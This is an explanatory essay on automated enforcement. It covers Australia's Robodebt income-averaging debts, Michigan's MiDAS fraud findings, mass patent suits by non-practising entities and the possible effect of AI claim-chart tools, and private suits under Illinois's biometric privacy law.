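The software took the income an employer had reported for a period, often a whole financial year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. It then compared this average with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the remaining steps. DHS invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported. If the recipient failed, DHS treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment of any benefits above what someone with that income was entitled to.

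Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses the job. The Australian financial year runs from July to June, so the worker has earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights. From January to June the worker earns nothing, truthfully reports earning nothing, and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The calculation then runs as follows:

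averaged income = A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight

debt = A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

DHS could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, bringing the total to A$6,435, even though the worker owes nothing. The average also understates the worker's income by A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, but the two errors don't cancel out because the worker received no benefit in those months.

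If the employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the software would have averaged the pay over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the recorded period. An expert witness to the Royal Commission reported on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that very few benefit recipients with earnings had stable incomes over the year. Staff had occasionally used averages before 2015, often when the recipient agreed that the figure matched their earnings. Under Robodebt, DHS used them whenever nobody supplied better information.

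### Who had to prove the debt

Under the Social Security Act, a person's entitlement depends on their actual income in each fortnight, so they owe a debt only if that income was too high for the benefit they received. Officers had been responsible for establishing this, which was the expensive part of the process. DHS avoided the expense by treating the annual income figure as proof of a debt and leaving recipients to disprove it.

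Recipients had difficulty disproving a debt because DHS asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officers could legally compel employers to answer, but recipients had to ask former employers themselves, and some of those businesses had closed. Staff designing the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that DHS would average it and bill them.

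Many others never replied. DHS wrote to former recipients at the last address it had, which could be years out of date, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. When people didn't respond, DHS raised a debt against them, much as a court enters a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, except that DHS was both the claimant and the decision-maker. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with. The notices didn't explain how it had calculated the amounts.

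Much of the work that DHS had tried to remove shifted to recipients, who searched for old payslips. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The Commission concluded that the promised savings were never achievable.

### Four years of legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The March 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's debts were accurate based on the available information. Officials had given the Ombudsman a misleading explanation of the 2014 advice.

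Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which set their debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and nobody asked for a final version. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

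That case led officials to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect in a second case, *Amato*, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It concluded that ministers and officials should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its faults had become obvious, instead of attacking its critics.

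The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

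The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and that November it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Divided equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would be less than A$300 each.

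The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2020. Two members of the class action challenged the old settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". Most people with a valid claim can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a close relative or partner died, where a Robodebt contributed to the death. About 125,000 people are due to receive money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, expects individual assessments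 to be paid from mid-2028, nearly nine years after the averaging stopped (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan automated accusations of fraud, which are more serious than debts. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, decide whether they were guilty and collect the penalties. The recession had left the agency billions of dollars in debt to the federal government, and auditors had found that it was missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

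MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' quarterly reports, according to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If an employer hadn't reported a person's weekly earnings, the software divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks. This was Robodebt's error over a shorter period. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March therefore appeared to have been paid while unemployed.

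The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, depending on whether they had chosen email or post, was found guilty of fraud by default. Some answers, such as "I needed the money", also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had said on the same form that they had not intentionally given false information. Michigan law defines this kind of fraud as intentional, but MiDAS had no way to assess intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency took it from tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for US$7,095 in benefits and a penalty of US$28,380.

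The state reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and reversed 93% of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). Among cases in which staff had taken some part, it had reversed about 44% of those reviewed by May 2017. The final figures, reported by MIRS News Service (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these, and the state reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000. Western Australia has no comparable figure for the seatbelt fines that drivers paid without contesting.

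The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so some people who had cheated must have benefited. The 93% and 85% therefore measure how often the state could not support its accusation, not how often claimants were innocent. The 44% is harder to interpret because staff often followed the same decision rules as the software. Their involvement was a safeguard only where they looked at something the software hadn't.

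Neither system was AI in the modern sense, because neither learned from data. Robodebt matched records and divided one number by another. MiDAS followed logic trees (sets of if-then rules that people had written in advance), as the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) notes.

### Whether manual checking had kept debts lawful

Before 2015, DHS could afford only 20,000 investigations, so it could raise few debts from its mismatches. Officers spent most of the investigation money finding out when people had earned their income, which the law required DHS to know. DHS therefore had evidence for the debts it raised. Robodebt raised debts without this investigation.

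In Michigan, too, staff had restrained enforcement. The court's opinion quotes a contractor's recommendation to automate to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive. Their reluctance was often good judgment, since the penalty was four times the overpayment and the legal test depended on intent, but an agency that believes its staff are too lenient may see it as a fault to correct.

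But another Australian error shows that manual work can give little protection. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a paper from Australia's Parliamentary Library, describes income apportionment, a practice that dates from at least 1991. Staff reviewing a person's benefits spread pay across the days of two benefit fortnights when they couldn't tell exactly when the person had earned it, or when the pay period straddled both fortnights. The law did not allow this either. In Klapdor's example, apportionment makes a casual worker who was entitled to A$526.50 over four weeks appear entitled to only A$463.80, which creates a debt of A$62.70.

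The practice may have affected 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.3 billion in total and raised against 2.9 million people, nearly seven times as many as Robodebt pursued. The unlawful part of that total is probably much smaller. Officials have been unable to establish when or why the practice began, but staff had used it for decades before it became public in 2023. Few people would go to a tribunal over A$62.70, even if they could tell that the sum was wrong.

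The cost of enforcement therefore protected people from unlawful debts raised without proper evidence, but not from mistakes in the method officers had learned. Both errors also lasted partly because challenging a debt took time, confidence and some understanding of the calculation, and most people paid or gave up. Easier appeals would have brought more Robodebt cases to the tribunal, although DHS was already disregarding tribunal decisions that went against it.

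### What a better model could have changed

A more capable model working from the same data would have failed in the same way. A tax record of A$26,000 looks the same for the warehouse worker, who earned it all by December and owes nothing, as for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year while on benefits and may owe thousands. A model trained on past cases might estimate which of the two is more likely, but that estimate would describe people with similar records, while the law bases the debt on what this person earned in each fortnight.

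AI could have helped with the work that Robodebt left out, such as reading payslips and bank statements, drafting requests to employers, spotting returned mail and picking out the mismatches most likely to be real. Done properly, this might have made lawful investigation cheap enough to cover far more than 20,000 files a year. Parliament could also have changed the rule to suit the data, as it did with legislation that made employment income much simpler to assess from December 2020. But better software alone would not have made the scheme lawful, because its planners had legal advice against averaging before they started and had promised savings that lawful checking would have reduced.

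Even a lawful version of the scheme would have raised the question of which debts to pursue. In its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Robodebt Royal Commission doubted that many of the real overpayments were large enough to justify disrupting someone's life years later. Some may have been worth less than they cost to recover. Under the old system, small and old debts were rarely pursued because there were too few officers. When checking is cheap, the limits have to be written into rules, which are open and apply to everyone, unlike the uneven limits that the cost of staff had imposed. The Commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which Parliament had abolished in 2016. In 2025 the government moved to raise the size of debt it would waive from A$200 to A$250.

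The same report asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms, a clear route to review and a body to audit the systems. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose earlier criticism of averaging helped one recipient win in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms so far protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

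### Automated enforcement since Robodebt

For debts affected by income apportionment, the government chose to compensate people rather than recalculate what they owed. Staff had been able to recalculate only a small proportion of the old debts they sampled. Under the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, people with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 can claim up to A$600. They have to apply, so this scheme also depends on people responding to a government agency about events that may have happened twenty years ago.

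Australia has been more cautious about machine learning in debt recovery, but older automation has continued. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the agency was testing such models but considered them "a long, long way" from ready. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were due to resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT system errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

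In November 2026 the tax office faced comparisons with Robodebt over its letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions. Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed that the office had paused the letters (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). The office defended its record by citing the A$2.2 billion it had collected in such liabilities. Robodebt's defenders had also cited the money recovered, a figure that included both lawful and unlawful debts.

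## Patent suits by companies that make no products

A company that enforces a patent keeps what it collects and answers mostly to its investors, whereas Australia's welfare agency had to answer to tribunals, an ombudsman and finally a Royal Commission. In the United States, some companies buy patents only to demand licence fees from businesses whose products arguably infringe them. Lawyers call these companies non-practising entities, or NPEs, because they don't make the inventions their patents cover. Critics call them patent trolls.

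Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* for 2025 attributes 55% of that year's US patent suits, and 90% of suits over software, hardware and networking, to non-practicing entities (NPEs). Unified Patents challenges patents on behalf of member companies, so it has an interest in the subject. It defines NPEs broadly, as companies that earn most of their revenue from licensing patents, which includes inventors living off their own work. But *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019), a study of lawsuits between 2005 and 2015, reports that NPEs had bought about 69% of the patents they held.

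### Claims and claim charts

A patent describes an invention at length and ends with numbered sentences called claims, which set its legal boundaries. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element the claim lists. Suppose a claim covers a website that stores a set of images, shows them one after another and lets the visitor change their order. An online shop doesn't infringe this claim if visitors can't reorder its slideshow.

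A claim chart is a table that sets out this comparison. One column lists the elements of the claim, and the other gives evidence that the product has each one, such as a screenshot or a page from the manual. In a weak chart, the evidence for one element usually fits it poorly. For instance, the chart might present the shop's "next" button as the control that changes the order.

Lawyers attacking a patent draw up the same table with an earlier invention in place of the product. If one earlier publication shows all three elements, the claim wasn't new and is invalid. It is also invalid if its differences from earlier work would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Patent examiners make this comparison before granting a patent, but they can miss earlier work, and a broad claim granted by mistake covers many products. Cohen and colleagues found that NPEs tend to assert broader,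 wordier patents than manufacturers do, and to assert them closer to expiration.

A patent owner therefore has to work both to detect infringement and to file suit. Someone has to find the products that might infringe, study how they work, and fill in a chart for each before drafting the complaint.

### The nuisance settlement

Suppose an NPE sues a software company over a weak claim. It has a 5% chance of winning, and a win would bring $400,000, so the claim is worth $20,000 on average. Defending the case through trial would cost the company $1 million, and in American lawsuits each side normally pays its own lawyers even when it wins. The NPE offers a licence for $50,000. The company compares two costs:

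fighting = $1,000,000 + (0.05 × $400,000) = $1,020,000

settling = $50,000

The company settles, and would do so even if it were certain to win, because winning would still cost $1 million. This is a nuisance settlement, which a defendant pays because defending the claim would cost more than settling it, whatever the claim's merit.

The non-practising entity (NPE) doesn't want a trial either, because it would lose money if it spent $300,000 on a claim worth $20,000. It can still press for a settlement, since the defendant starts paying lawyers as soon as the suit arrives. A software developer quoted on Techdirt's *patent trolls* page puts the cost of even an initial defence at around $50,000, which explains why settlement offers tend to fall just below that figure.

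The two sides' costs diverge further in discovery, when each must hand over documents and produce witnesses. A company that makes a product has years of records about it and engineers who can testify, while an NPE has very little to hand over. Maynard Nexsen's *Patent Trolls* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies facing such suits, describes NPEs threatening to raise their price if the defendant lets the case reach discovery. It estimates that a defence can cost 10 to 25 times the fee demanded, and in the example it costs 20 times as much.

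The business depends on suing many companies. Suppose the NPE spends $10,000 on each suit, covering the chart, the complaint and the court's fee, and files 100 of them for $1 million. If 60 defendants pay $50,000, it collects $3 million, drops the other 40 suits and keeps $2 million. To break even, it needs only a certain share of its targets to pay:

share that must pay = cost of a suit / settlement = $10,000 / $50,000 = 20%

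If software cuts the cost of a suit to $1,000, a non-practicing entity (NPE) that settles for $50,000 breaks even when 2% of defendants pay. It can profit from patents so weak that 97 defendants in 100 refuse to settle. It can also pursue much smaller businesses. Suing shops that would pay at most $5,000 loses money at $10,000 a suit, but at $1,000 a suit the NPE breaks even if one shop in five pays that amount.

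This assumes that defence stays expensive. If AI also cut the cost of defending a case from $1 million to $100,000, and the NPE lowered its offer in proportion to $5,000, then at $1,000 a suit it would again need 20% of its targets to pay. Its return on each dollar would be the same as before, but the same budget would pay for ten times as many suits. Defence costs seem unlikely to fall by the same proportion at first, because AI can easily write a complaint, which is mostly text. Software can sort a defendant's documents, but the company must still collect them, and its engineers must still testify.

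Making the loser pay, a remedy that Landes and Posner doubted, is particularly weak against NPEs. American judges can order an NPE to pay the defendant's legal fees in exceptional cases, but an NPE often puts each patent in a separate company that owns nothing else, so there may be little to collect. Techdirt links patent owner Leigh Rothschild's companies to more than 1,300 lawsuits. When a lawyer said publicly that these companies never paid what they owed, Rothschild sued for defamation, lost, and now owes the lawyer money.

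### Who gets sued

There is a reasonable defence of NPEs, which is that small inventors can't afford to sue large companies that copy them. On this view, NPEs supply the money and expertise to sue, and large companies infringe less because they know someone will sue them. Cohen and colleagues used about 21,300 NPE lawsuits and financial data on publicly traded defendants to test whether NPEs choose targets as they would if they were policing infringement. They could not observe whether a defendant had infringed, because most cases settle before discovery gets far.

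A company's cash was one of the best predictors of whether it would be sued by a non-practicing entity (NPE), a company that makes no products. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash raised the chance of an NPE suit by 7.4 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Cash from parts of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement mattered almost as much as cash from the accused part. A company could be sued over its information technology even if all its revenue came from lumber. Cash did not predict patent suits by manufacturers, or suits over contracts, injuries or employment.

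NPEs also seemed to prefer defendants who would find it hard to fight. Companies busy with unrelated lawsuits were about 19% more likely to face an NPE suit, and those with small legal teams were also more likely to be sued. NPEs were more likely to sue after a sudden windfall, which a company could hardly have saved up in advance. This makes it less likely that the link between cash and lawsuits arises because infringers hoard cash when they expect to be sued.

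Companies that settled with a non-practicing entity (NPE) or lost to one in court cut their research and development spending by about 20% compared with similar companies. The comparison can't rule out hidden differences between the two groups, but the cut is too large to dismiss. Earlier estimates suggest that inventors receive only a small fraction of what NPEs win. The case for NPEs is strongest for small inventors who sue on their own behalf. The tendency to sue companies with more cash came mostly from large firms that buy up patents, and these inventors did not show it.

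### Letters to small businesses

The best-known campaign against small businesses hardly used the courts. In 2012 and 2013 MPHJ Technology Investments, which said its patents covered scanning a document straight to email, sent letters to more than 16,000 small businesses across the United States. It sent them through dozens of subsidiaries with obscure names and typically asked for around $1,000 per employee for using an ordinary office scanner. A law firm later sent letters threatening a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the senders did not really intend to sue when they made these threats, and MPHJ settled with the agency in 2014.

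Vermont's attorney general sued MPHJ in 2013, and the state passed the first law against bad-faith patent demands the same year. More than 30 states followed. These laws generally let the recipient of a demand sue the sender, and they list signs of bad faith for judges to consider, such as a letter that doesn't identify the patent, doesn't explain how the recipient infringes, or demands payment within an unreasonably short time.

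Cohen and colleagues mention such legislation as one reason for a widely reported decline in demand letters. The other is that a letter alone became less convincing once so many NPEs were willing to sue. Both explanations are hard to test because nobody records private letters.

AI may weaken the state laws against bad-faith patent demand letters. These laws treat missing detail as evidence of bad faith, which is sensible when detail takes work, because a sender who mails thousands of identical letters won't have studied each recipient's scanner. Software that reads a company's website and produces a plausible claim chart could add the missing detail to every letter without making the infringement claim any stronger. Judges would then have to decide whether the letter's explanation is right, which takes much longer than checking whether there is one.

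### Inter partes review

Congress created a cheaper way to get rid of a bad patent, called inter partes review, which became available in September 2012. Anyone except the patent's owner can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US patent office, to cancel claims that earlier patents or publications show to be old or obvious. The challenger files a petition, usually with charts comparing each claim with the earlier work, and the office decides whether to accept ("institute") the challenge. If it does, administrative judges with technical training hear both sides and normally rule within a year. Meanwhile, the judge in a related lawsuit often pauses it, which postpones discovery.

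A patent office review costs much less than a federal trial but still too much for the smallest disputes. In 2025 the office's fees for a review that reached a decision were just over $50,000, not including lawyers' fees. A company facing a $50,000 demand therefore saves nothing by seeking one. Reviews help most when the demand is large, or when an organisation acting for many defendants brings the challenge.

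The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Study of High-Volume Filers and Domestic University-Related Patentees in District Court Litigation* (2025) examined the 20 most active patent plaintiffs from 2019 to 2024. They were involved in 2,192 lawsuits, and challengers filed 162 petitions against their patents, or about 7 for every 100 lawsuits. The rate was 83 per 100 for universities, which sue far less often and whose cases last longer. The high-volume filers' completed cases lasted less than six months on average.

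The 7 in 100 figure overstates how often defendants used the process against a typical high-volume filer. Three of the 20 companies accounted for 158 of the 162 petitions. The other 17 were involved in about 1,800 lawsuits and faced four petitions, all from organisations they hadn't sued. The study didn't match suits to petitions, and a short case could also end in a fair price for a valid patent. Still, the office's cheaper route was hardly a threat to most high-volume filers.

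### The rise in 2025

The patent office began restricting these reviews in early 2025. It can refuse a petition for reasons unrelated to the patent's merits, such as an upcoming court ruling on the same patent. In February 2025 Coke Morgan Stewart, then acting director, withdrew guidance that had limited such refusals, and in March took over the decisions personally. From October the new director, John Squires, decided whether to accept each petition at all, usually without a written explanation, according to *Q1 in Review* (2026) by RPX, which sells companies protection against patent suits.

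The patent office accepted 64.6% of the challenges to the patents of non-practicing entities (NPEs) that it decided in the first quarter of 2025, fewer than 15% in the third quarter, and 33.6% in the fourth. Unified Patents counted 21.6% more NPE lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, and 12% more patent suits of all kinds, for a total of 4,531. RPX's *Q4 in Review* (2026) put the increases at almost 19% and nearly 16%, respectively. Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* reported that 2025 had more patent suits than any year of the past decade, and that lawyers thought the new policies were the likely cause.

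Refusing reviews could plausibly encourage lawsuits, because a suit is then less likely to pause, so the defendant reaches discovery sooner and has more reason to settle. But it's doubtful that this explains the high-volume filers' suits, since the USPTO study found that their defendants had seldom asked for a review even when the office accepted most petitions. The change probably mattered more for larger suits. It may also have encouraged high-volume filers if the possibility of a review had kept some of them from suing, but counts of petitions can't be used to measure that effect.

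### The pullback and rebound in 2026

Filings of patent suits in the first quarter of 2026 were 21.6% below those of a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026), an article by patent lawyers who called the drop unexpected. The patent office was still refusing most challenges at the time, which suggests that the rules alone don't drive the volume of suits. Prolific filers who settle quickly accounted for most of the drop. Cedar Lane Technologies, the busiest plaintiff in the USPTO study, filed 52 suits in 2025 but only 10 in 2026 by early June.

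According to Unified Patents' *Reports*, NPEs filed about 480 suits in the first quarter of 2026, 507 in the second and 650 in the third. Over the same quarters, the share of challenges to their patents that the patent office accepted rose from 24% to 50% to 59%. Suits increased while the rules were becoming less favourable to NPEs, the reverse of the pattern lawyers had inferred from 2025. At the pace of the first nine months, NPEs would file about 2,200 suits in 2026, compared with roughly 2,500 in 2025 and 2,100 in 2024.

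The rising acceptance rate is a misleading measure of how easy it is to challenge a patent. Companies filed 97 petitions for inter partes review between July and September 2026, down from 327 in the same months of 2025. *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents* (Gedlu and Mullin, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports these figures and argues that many companies have stopped trying. Those that still file probably pick their strongest cases, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the office had not become more willing to accept petitions.

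Many companies have turned to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination, in which the challenger asks the office to look at a patent again but takes no further part. Requests rose by 66% in 2025, but this has made up for only part of the loss, and total challenges fell by 27% in the first nine months of 2026. In April the office began letting patent owners argue against a request before the office decides whether to proceed. A rule that would bar many inter partes reviews outright is in its last stage of White House review, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*.

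Changes in procedure, or the prospect of them, have previously affected when and where plaintiffs sue. Managing IP's *US patent litigation report* recorded 291 new patent suits in a single week when plaintiffs feared a reform pending in the Senate, and 87 the week after. In April 2022 Colm Connolly, a federal judge in Delaware, ordered parties in his court to disclose who was funding their cases. Research by Korok Ray at Texas A&M University, summarised by Unified Patents, found that Delaware's share of patent suits fell from 22.2% in 2017–2020 to 11.1% in 2025, while the share in the Eastern District of Texas, which has no such rule, grew to 29.1%. The order seems to have affected where plaintiffs sue more than whether they sue.

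Judges have also acted directly against mass filing. Some patent owners sue hundreds of online sellers in one case, accusing them of copying, and often win default judgments because the sellers never respond. In August 2025 John Kness, a federal judge in Illinois, criticised a "deluge" of these cases, and a month later a judge in New Jersey limited each complaint to one seller or a group run by the same operator. RPX suggests that such orders may help explain lower numbers over three calendar quarters, although such sellers still made up 57% of all patent defendants added in early 2026. These plaintiffs often sell products themselves, but they file in bulk as NPEs do. Limiting each complaint to one seller restores some of the cost of suing.

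### IP Edge changes its business

IP Edge, a Texas firm, was for years the largest patent plaintiff by volume. It sued more than 150 defendants in one quarter of 2021, according to RPX's *IP Edge Keeps Up the Pace, Goes to Trial in Q3* (2021). It recruited people with little or no patent experience to own small companies, transferred patents to those companies, and ran their lawsuits through a consulting business its principals owned. Most of the suits settled quickly.

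Connolly's inquiries into who really controlled the plaintiffs led the firm to stop this part of its business in late 2022. He suggested that the arrangement might have involved fraud on the patent office and referred it to the Justice Department.

IP Edge now describes a different business. Gautham Bodepudi, one of its founders, told Bloomberg in April 2026 that it was involved in 10 to 15 cases and had arranged more than $120 million of possible insurance-backed funding within a year. One case, which Bodepudi called a half-billion-dollar case, was against Samsung over Wi-Fi patents and settled shortly before trial. Companies linked to the old model have also begun receiving patents again, so the firm may not have entirely given up filing large numbers of suits.

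A plaintiff that brings a few large cases instead of a hundred small ones must be ready for trial, so it needs a patent that can survive one. Investors and insurers will also examine the merits before they put money in. Outside funding has grown quickly. Ray's team identified funders behind about 6% of patent suits in 2010–2012 and about 25% in 2025. Funding helps plaintiffs afford to bring strong claims, but it also lets them hold out for more money, so defendants may face fewer suits and larger bills.

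### What AI tools do on each side

Sacra's *AI Screening for Patent Enforcement*, a market analysis, describes software that plaintiffs, patent owners and litigation funders can use to choose their cases. One product, from the company &AI, drafts claim charts. Sacra expects it to become a tool for screening whole portfolios, narrowing 500 or 5,000 patents to the few patents, products and defendants worth a campaign. Other vendors already advertise ranked lists of likely infringers. Sacra treats choosing targets as more expensive than drafting any one chart. The analysis covers both products in use and a market that vendors hope to build, and it has little information on how often the charts are right.

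The defence can use similar software to search for earlier inventions and match them to each element of a claim. Requests for reexamination depend on such searches. In October 2025 Unified Patents filed a request against an online chat patent that its owner had asserted against 29 companies. AI is at least as well suited to this search as to the plaintiff's work, because the documents are public and the law defines what to look for. One good search can also help every defendant facing the same patent. But a judge or the patent office must still act on what the search finds, and since 2025 the office has been less willing to review challenges to patents.

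No available evidence ties the rise in suits to these tools. The 2025 increase came just after the patent office changed its rules, while outside funding was also growing. If cheap drafting had caused the increase, high-volume filers should have benefited most, yet they cut back most in early 2026 while the tools kept improving. Neither the rules nor AI explains the rebound that summer well. Plaintiffs don't disclose which software they use, and a suit with an AI-drafted chart looks like any other.

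High-volume filers also had little left to save on drafting. A company that sues 85 businesses over one patent can reuse most of its complaint, and Maynard Nexsen advises defendants to look for "copy and paste" errors such as a chart with the wrong company's name. These filers are limited by the supply of usable patents and of lawyers willing to sign the complaints, and by judges like Connolly who ask questions. AI could therefore matter more to plaintiffs looking for a few valuable cases. IP Edge has moved in that direction, though nothing shows that AI caused the change.

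If cheap claim charts revive the nuisance business, they may do so first through demand letters, which cost even less than lawsuits and can be sent to businesses too small to be worth suing. The letters would not appear in court records unless a recipient refused to pay and the sender sued.

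## Privacy and accessibility laws enforced through private suits

A computer can find and count violations of some privacy and accessibility laws with hardly any argument, whereas a patent plaintiff has to argue that a product fits the wording of a claim, and that argument can fail. In Illinois, a company violates the biometric privacy law when its time clock reads the fingerprint of a worker who never consented, and the clock logs every reading. Under federal disability law, a shop can face a lawsuit because the pictures on its website lack descriptions, which a free program can detect in seconds. Private plaintiffs bring nearly all the cases in both fields.

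Little of this automation is AI. Time clocks compare a worker's fingerprint with a stored one, and standard website scanners apply fixed rules. More recently, people have begun using AI to recognise faces, find faults the scanners miss, and draft complaints without a lawyer.

### Counting fingerprint scans in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to get a person's informed consent before collecting or sharing their fingerprint, face scan or similar data. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for their actual loss or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Plaintiffs filed nearly 2,000 suits between 2017 and early 2023, according to a Reuters count cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023).

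The statute awards these sums "for each violation" without explaining how to count violations when a worker uses the same scanner every day. That question became urgent in *Cothron v. White Castle*, which began as a dispute over whether an employee had sued too late. Cothron had scanned a fingerprint for years to use the hamburger chain's computer system, and the suit was on time only if every scan, not just the first, gave rise to a claim. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Illinois held by four votes to three that a claim arises with every scan. The ruling made Cothron's suit timely and appeared to multiply the damages.

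Consider an employee who scans in and out of work and in and out of lunch, 250 days a year:

scans in a year = 4 × 250 = 1,000

damages per scan, negligent = 1,000 × $1,000 = $1,000,000

damages per scan, intentional or reckless = 1,000 × $5,000 = $5,000,000

If the clock also sent each scan to an outside payroll company without consent, both totals could double, because sharing the data is a separate violation. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*, White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, which the employee above would reach in less than two years at the lower rate.

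Under the deterrence formula, a penalty far above the harm is justified only where most offenders escape. A class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, can bring a whole workforce into court, and the company's records show how often each person scanned. The company is then almost certain to pay for each breach.

The Illinois judges recognized that damages could destroy businesses. They wrote that nothing in the act suggested legislators wanted that result, that damages appeared to be optional, and that the legislature should make its intent clear. But a judge's power to reduce an award gives defendants limited protection, because a company that might owe billions has a strong reason to settle before a judge decides how much to reduce it.

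### One recovery per person

The legislature responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. The same limit applies to sharing. The employee with 1,000 scans can now claim $1,000 or $5,000 for the collection, down from $1 million or $5 million.

When damages were counted per scan, delay in stopping was ruinous for a company. Under a per-person count, once a company has taken one unlawful scan from each worker, further scans add nothing to the damages, so it has little financial reason to stop, at least until it hires someone new.

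The amendment didn't mention cases that plaintiffs had already filed. Most judges in Chicago's federal court and the Illinois state courts who considered the issue held that the amendment did not apply to those cases, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. One such judge thought that whether someone had been injured once or a thousand times was plainly a question of substance. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, disagreed in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Illinois applies changes in remedies to pending cases, and the court reasoned that the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not companies' duties or the rule about when a claim arises.

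Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that a railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have sought $7.5 million, but under a federal court's decision he can now recover at most $5,000. The court was predicting how Illinois courts would interpret state law, and those courts need not follow its ruling, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect it to reduce settlements anyway.

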